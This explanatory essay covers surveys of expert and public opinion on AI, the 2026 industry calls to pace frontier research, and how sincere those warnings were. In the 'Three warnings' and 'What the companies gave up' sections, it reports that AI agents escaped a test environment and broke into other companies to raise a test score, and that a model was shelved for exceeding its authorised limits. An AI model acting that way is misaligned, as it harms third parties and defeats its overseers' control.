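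Superforecasters have moved a long way since XPT, where they expected advanced AI much later than the experts did. The 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

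The measured gap between experts and the public depends on the question. Only 18% of the public expected a positive effect in the Annenberg survey, compared with 42% in LEAP. Annenberg asked about ten years rather than 20, and 35% of its respondents chose the option that good and bad effects would be equal. A Pew survey published in April 2025 found a still wider gap, with 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public expecting a positive effect on the country over 20 years.

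Experts know more about AI than the public does, but that doesn't make them better judges of whether it will be good for everyone. Many of them chose the field because they liked it, and they are more likely than most people to profit from its success. Their views deserve more weight on what AI will be able to do, though even there the public's typical forecast for the end of 2026 was not much worse than theirs. All three groups in the survey were asked to predict the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by then, and each group's median was between three and three and a half hours. A model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

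### Differences between countries

Opinion differs more between countries than between American parties. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, which Stanford's AI Index republished in 2025, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

Evidence about what AI can do is much the same everywhere, so it can hardly explain a gap of more than 40 points. People in countries that have grown rich quickly may associate new technology with rising incomes, while people in rich countries may see more to lose. Trust in governments and companies also varies between countries. Some of the gap probably comes from the survey method. Ipsos interviews people online, and its samples in countries such as China and Indonesia are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population. People in some countries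 are also more likely to agree with any statement they are given. None of this makes one country's opinion more accurate than another's, since AI could do more good in some countries than in others.

### "The left is missing out on AI"

Left-wing writers' views on AI became the subject of a dispute in early 2026. Polls of ordinary Democrats don't measure those views. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that much of the left has convinced itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore at the same time. It raises the question of whether moral objections to AI companies lead people to deny what AI can do.

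The essay quotes four left-wing magazines, *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, as saying that language models only predict words or rearrange old text. The writer Cory Doctorow calls them "spicy autocomplete". The essay traces this view to Emily Bender's argument that text alone cannot teach meaning. It objects that Bender makes her claim "in principle", so no improvement in the models could count against it. It also argues that people who repeat the claim mistake a philosophical definition for a measurement of ability.

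It also compares the use of "just" in "AI just predicts the next word" to the argument against climate science that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. That sounds like too little to matter if you don't know how the gas absorbs heat. A simple description of how something works gives little indication of how large its effects are.

The essay's best evidence is a forecast about AI capabilities. In autumn 2025, *n+1* wrote that improvement was already slowing and would stall. Within weeks, three companies released much stronger models, which contradicted the forecast, but one mistaken forecast isn't enough to show why the magazine expected a stall.

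The essay offers an explanation that does not depend on bias. Researchers who expected rapid progress moved to companies, which had the computing power, and those who stayed in universities were more doubtful. Left-wing readers trust universities and distrust companies, so they hear mostly from doubters. This is plausible, but academics and industry staff gave broadly similar forecasts in LEAP's first results, which counts against it. The essay also cites a survey in which 44% of Republican political consultants and 28% of Democratic ones used AI for work every day. Their habits may reflect their clients or their employers' rules as much as their beliefs about AI.

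Quotations chosen to support a thesis can't establish how common a view is. The essay lists exceptions, including Sanders and several large newspapers and magazines that lean left. New Left Review's *Unlearning Machines* is a clearer exception. It calls recent language models technological marvels and argues for "dread" rather than dismissal, because a small group of companies controls them. Yet it sets aside forecasts of what the models might become, calling warnings about AGI a distraction from present harm.

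Gita Jackson replied to Transformer in the Aftermath article *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*. Jackson writes that leftists are enthusiastic about high-speed trains and mRNA vaccines, and that they judge AI by who benefits from it. In Jackson's view, workers have so far gained nothing, while companies exaggerate what their models can do to raise money. This moral and economic objection could be right however capable AI becomes.

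But Jackson also insists that the models are fancy pattern-matchers that cannot reason, and cites as evidence that they often miscount the letters in "strawberry". Earlier models, which process text in chunks rather than single letters, were well known for this mistake, but it is weak evidence about reasoning in general. Jackson therefore holds both beliefs that the essay connects, though this doesn't show that one caused the other.

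The influence could also run the other way, since someone who thinks AI is useless will find its energy use and its effect on workers harder to excuse. Or distrust of technology companies could lead people both to doubt that AI is useful and to think it harmful. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer whom the essay quotes, points out that the industry had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, which he considers useless for production. Someone who remembers that has reason to discount the industry's next claim and to dislike the people making it.

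In another correction to the essay, a historian commented that humanities scholars are mainly upset that students use AI to avoid learning, which students could do only if the AI worked reasonably well. The historian described the belief that ChatGPT gets everything wrong as a way of coping with that problem. This is one person's impression, but it matches the motive suggested in the essay.

The evidence for denial among ordinary Democrats is mixed. In the Annenberg survey, 57% of Democrats expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, the same as among Republicans. Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, which is hard to reconcile with thinking that AI is only autocomplete. But in the ABC poll, 29% of Democrats saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, compared with 42% of Republicans. Democrats therefore tend to expect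 more harm and less everyday usefulness, which is consistent with a general dislike of AI influencing their answers to both questions.

Moral views can change factual ones on other subjects. In 2013 the psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto reported that essays about whether the death penalty was morally right also shifted readers' beliefs about its costs and benefits, even though the essays did not discuss its effects. A similar experiment could test the claim that moral objection to AI causes disbelief in its abilities. Researchers would randomly assign some people to read, for example, about how little AI companies pay the workers who label their data. They would then ask everyone to predict how a new model will score on a set of tasks, paying them for accuracy. The workers' pay has no bearing on the scores, so lower predictions from those who had read about it would be good evidence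 for the claim.

To find out how widespread the effect is, pollsters would need to ask what AI can do separately from whether it is good, and follow the same people for several years, but few do. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, and names only two recurring YouGov surveys among the exceptions. One asks whether robots will ever become more intelligent than people, which at least measures an expectation about capability. If the share of Democrats who say yes fell as their concern about AI rose, while the share of Republicans who say yes did not fall, the essay's claim would look much stronger.

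## 2025 and 2026: warnings from inside the AI companies and how they were received

In 2025, most researchers who answered a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) doubted that current methods would produce AGI. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of the companies that rely on those methods warned that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could control. Both groups could be right, because AI could become hard to control without matching people at everything.

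The AAAI survey accompanied a report by 24 researchers led by the society's president, Francesca Rossi. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI.

Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to Teun van der Weij's *Shortform*, so most had no inside view of the newest systems. Respondents could also choose which of the report's themes to answer questions about, and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body, according to AAAI's report (2025). The 76% may therefore come from far fewer than 475 people.

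Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* went beyond the survey's findings. Researchers can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI soon, as at least 18% did in the Cybernews poll.

The 2025 AAAI report also traces researchers' reluctance to speculate about the future to the AI winters, and notes that a good number of leading academics have speculated anyway. In 2009, a panel of the same society had attributed such speculation to futurists and science-fiction authors.

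### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most developed sceptical argument of 2025 was about the speed of social change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) accept that AI may matter as much as electricity or the internet, which they also call normal technologies. But they expect its effects to take decades, because a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes an economy, and there is a limit to how fast each stage can happen.

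Narayanan's slides on the paper give an example of each stage. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Individuals adopt the product and make simple apps with it. Finally, organisations and habits adapt, perhaps until people expect software made for them personally.

Between the first two stages, a model that can do a task has to become a product that does it reliably. An AI agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete only 36% of 20-step tasks without a mistake (0.95²⁰). Tests of the model alone don't show whether the product is useful.

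The need for safety slows deployment further. Driverless cars took longer than expected because unusual situations kept arising that only driving on real roads could reveal. Prospect adds that hospital AI systems meant to predict conditions such as sepsis often failed in real use.

Even people who adopt a product may use it little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

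Adaptation takes the longest. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the building around the flow of work, and retrained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore mainly dispute how quickly AI will change the economy, and their argument holds even if AI systems improve fast. They are also less worried about the outcome, since slow adoption gives people time to find and fix problems.

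*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. This objection is strongest inside the AI companies, because they can use their own models for research without persuading anyone else, while a hospital can refuse a new system for years. The share of Anthropic's code written by its Claude models rose from almost none to over 80% in little more than a year. Narayanan and Kapoor think research has speed limits too, including its need for feedback from real use. If they are wrong, AI could improve very quickly while most offices and hospitals changed slowly.

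### Three warnings

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing such research if that became necessary. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US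 for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

They did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed on many points. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer, a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

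Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, took the statement as unmistakable evidence that many employees expected AI research to accelerate soon and were terrified. The statement is good evidence that many took the possibility seriously, but someone who saw a 5% chance of a dangerous acceleration could also have signed. The signatories were self-selected, and Google alone has well over 100,000 employees, though most don't work on AI models.

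John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the public letter partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. People have common knowledge of something when they all know it and know that the others know it, which remedies pluralistic ignorance. The letter, signed by a thousand colleagues and endorsed by both OpenAI and Anthropic, came fairly close to the fire alarm that Yudkowsky had said AGI would not have.

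In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that companies should slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together toward a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

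In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits, and those countries would then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

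In the same month, Hinton and Bengio published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, with co-authors including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Hinton had left Google, Bengio was an academic, and Pachocki and Clark worked for direct competitors, so no single commercial interest explains why all four co-authored it.

### Which claims the critics disputed

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

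Other prominent people were unconvinced by the warnings or by the larger claims about AI that autumn, but for different reasons:

| Person | Position in autumn 2026 | Claim in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, is not AGI | What AI can do, and when |
| Yann LeCun | Language models will not lead to human-level intelligence | What this kind of AI can do |
| Ramez Naam, a writer and investor | There is little sign of an intelligence explosion in the data | When |
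| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | The industry does not need to slow down together, and Meta had delayed a model itself | Whether the result will be bad without coordination |
| Donald Trump | America must win the race | Whether the result will be bad |

None of them focused on the remaining claim, how much AI will change the economy, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

Marcus and LeCun could be entirely right without answering Amodei's warning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not AGI, and Amodei feared that more capable agents would have the same faults the following year. Naam's objection is more damaging, because Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI progress had sped up. In November METR, by then one of Anthropic's outside evaluators, reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That supports Amodei's claim that progress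 had sped up. But an intelligence explosion requires progress to keep getting faster, and a one-time doubling only turns two years of progress into one.

Trump seems to have accepted more of the forecast than Marcus or LeCun did. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests that he expects AI to be important. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Trump and the newspaper both treat AI as a source of national power, and a government that shares this view may race to develop AI because it believes the forecasts.

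In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that competition makes serious harm more likely, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company asking for a slowdown was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. His objection holds even if Amodei is sincere and right about the technology.

### "Criti-hype"

Some readers dismissed Amodei's essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Quartz had responded similarly to a long essay he published in January, describing it as a positioning statement as well as a threat assessment. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic and Musk's xAI were courting investors while their leaders called for restraint.

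The historian of technology Lee Vinsel offered a word for part of this suspicion in a 2021 essay. "Criti-hype" is criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about a technology but presents the promised benefits as dangers. For example, someone who warns that a company's advertisements can control people's minds has believed the company's sales pitch and is repeating it. Vinsel was mainly criticising academics and journalists, but an AI company that warns about its own product is both promoter and critic.

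Vinsel complained that such critics don't check whether the technology works as its promoters claim, so the best response is to check. Parts of Amodei's case hold up when checked. The attack on Hugging Face happened to another company, and METR investigated it. Other parts can't be checked yet, including his prediction about the internet and his belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. A reader can accept the claims that have been checked and discount the ones that can't be, even though they appear in the same essay.

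The AAAI report mentions the suspicion that companies emphasise extreme outcomes to make their work look important and to distract from harm they already cause. It adds that it is reasonable to question whether a company benefits from saying its product could end humanity. Investors may like to hear that a product is powerful, but customers, insurers and regulators may like it less.

### Cheap and costly signals

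In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained why some acts reveal what a person privately knows. All job applicants can claim to be capable, so employers learn little from the claim. They learn more from a qualification if less capable applicants would find it too difficult or expensive to obtain.

The same reasoning applies to a company that calls AI dangerous. Suppose the company gains B from being believed, through investment, goodwill or rules that suit it, and that an act demonstrating its concern costs C. If its leaders really fear the danger, they also value the added safety, by an amount V. A bluffing company will act only if B is greater than C, while a sincere one will act if B + V is greater than C. The act therefore distinguishes them only when:

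B < C < B + V

For example, let B be 4 and V be 8. Both companies will make a statement that costs nothing. Only the sincere one will do something that costs 10, because it gains 12 and the bluffing one gains 4. But if the act also spares the company a lawsuit that would cost 7, the bluffing company gains 11 and acts too. An expensive act can therefore be a poor signal of sincerity if it brings other benefits.

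| Act | Cost | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|
| Employees sign a letter their employers endorse | Very low | Reputation among colleagues |
| Amodei calls for a slowdown | Low | Publicity, and rules that burden competitors |
| Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside evaluators | Staff time, and some risk to trade secrets | Reassuring customers and regulators |
| OpenAI pauses training after the July break-ins | Lost time | Preventing another break-in and the legal claims it could bring |
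| OpenAI shelves the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales, and ground lost to competitors | Avoiding lawsuits over a faulty product |
| Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Lost time against close competitors | Protecting valuable software from theft |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors | A short delay for each model | Influencing the law that Congress might pass |

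Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. He reportedly left before his shares had vested. Giving up that money is a costly signal, which suggests that he believed his warning, though he could still be wrong.

### What the companies gave up

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The news came from a press report, so it looks less like advertising than a warning published by the company would. However, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve an agent that exceeds its instructions, even if it did not expect AI to transform civilisation. A customer whose agent broke into another firm could sue, and OpenAI had already had one such incident. The decision is good evidence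 that OpenAI thought the model was hard to control, but weak evidence that it expected an intelligence explosion.

Anthropic sent a more deliberate signal by moving the start of training for its next model from November to January. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed what Anthropic had already done. He still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he said the company would wait longer to start training if its safety work was not ready.

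Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, while small-scale research continued.

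A six-week delay matters in this industry. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Competitors did not wait, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four models since mid-October. It also quotes the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, who objected that strict rules would favour companies rich enough to employ large legal teams.

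The stock market's reaction makes the cost harder to judge. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November at $83 a share, and the price had briefly fallen below that. On the morning of the essay it rose about 8%, to $98.85. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell the same day. Investors had noticed a passage in which Amodei said Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude had sped up this work. The essay was about restraint, but it apparently convinced some of them that Anthropic's product was powerful, much as the idea of criti-hype would suggest. Anthropic's shares may have risen for other reasons, though, and one morning's price doesn't show why Amodei wrote the essay.

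Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word that training would otherwise have started in November. Evaluators with full access could check, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, to protect their trade secrets. Both companies scaled back their promise of full access once it became a burden.

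The 14-day rule is the action most closely tied to the fear of runaway self-improvement, since it bars Anthropic from using a new frontier model to make later models more capable until people have had time to study it. It is also among the least burdensome. Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a two-week wait is hopelessly short. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. For the sake of argument, he supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a critical level. Waiting 14 days per generation would then add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September. These totals are upper limits,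 because a company can spend the wait on other work it would have had to do anyway.

Competition may explain the gap between what Amodei recommends and what Anthropic does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would prefer that both slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. A company facing this dilemma may sincerely want a 90-day law and still adopt only a 14-day rule on its own. A company that wanted credit for caution while giving up little would do the same, so Anthropic's 14-day rule is consistent with either motive.

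Together, the delays make pure marketing an unlikely explanation, since there are cheaper ways to advertise. They are stronger evidence that the companies had trouble securing their current systems than that they expected an intelligence explosion.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel offers a broader view of expert opinion than warnings from company insiders, but many readers misunderstood a figure in its first results.

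In 2025 the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that experts gave the rapid scenario only a 23% chance.

The forecasters were asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not how likely the rapid scenario was. An answer of 23% for "rapid" could come from a forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it, or from one who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. The first forecaster is sure that most of the panel will choose a different scenario.

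Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less had no lower option, which might have made slow progress seem faster than it was. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. The author added that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

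In December 2025, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. This dealt with the first criticism but could not remove any effect the scenarios had already had on the answers.

### Who changed their minds

The LEAP survey of April and May 2026 doesn't have the first problem. But the experts' median date for AGI is 2050 only on the assumption that most of the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. The median expert thought that 80% likely. On the same assumption, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

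People often drop the condition when they quote the date. Multiplying by 80% gives the approximate chances without it:

| Year | Chance of AGI if the panel recognises it before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The chance of AGI therefore reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers. Even so, a one in five chance of AGI by 2039 is hard to reconcile with confidence that it will arrive within a few years, or with a confident dismissal of it.

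Since summer 2025, both groups had also raised their average rating of how important AI will be by 2040. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average on Nate Silver's scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had started out more doubtful, moved about twice as far. Individual ratings changed in both directions, with 15% of all participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

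The share of experts who thought AI would most probably be the "technology of the century", like electricity, also rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice rose from "technology of the decade", like credit cards, to "technology of the century". Since Narayanan and Kapoor call electricity a normal technology, many experts were moving towards their view of how important AI would be. But the experts forecast that AI would be this important by 2040, which leaves much less time for the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

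The survey closed on 11 May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the warnings that followed cannot be what changed these forecasters' minds.
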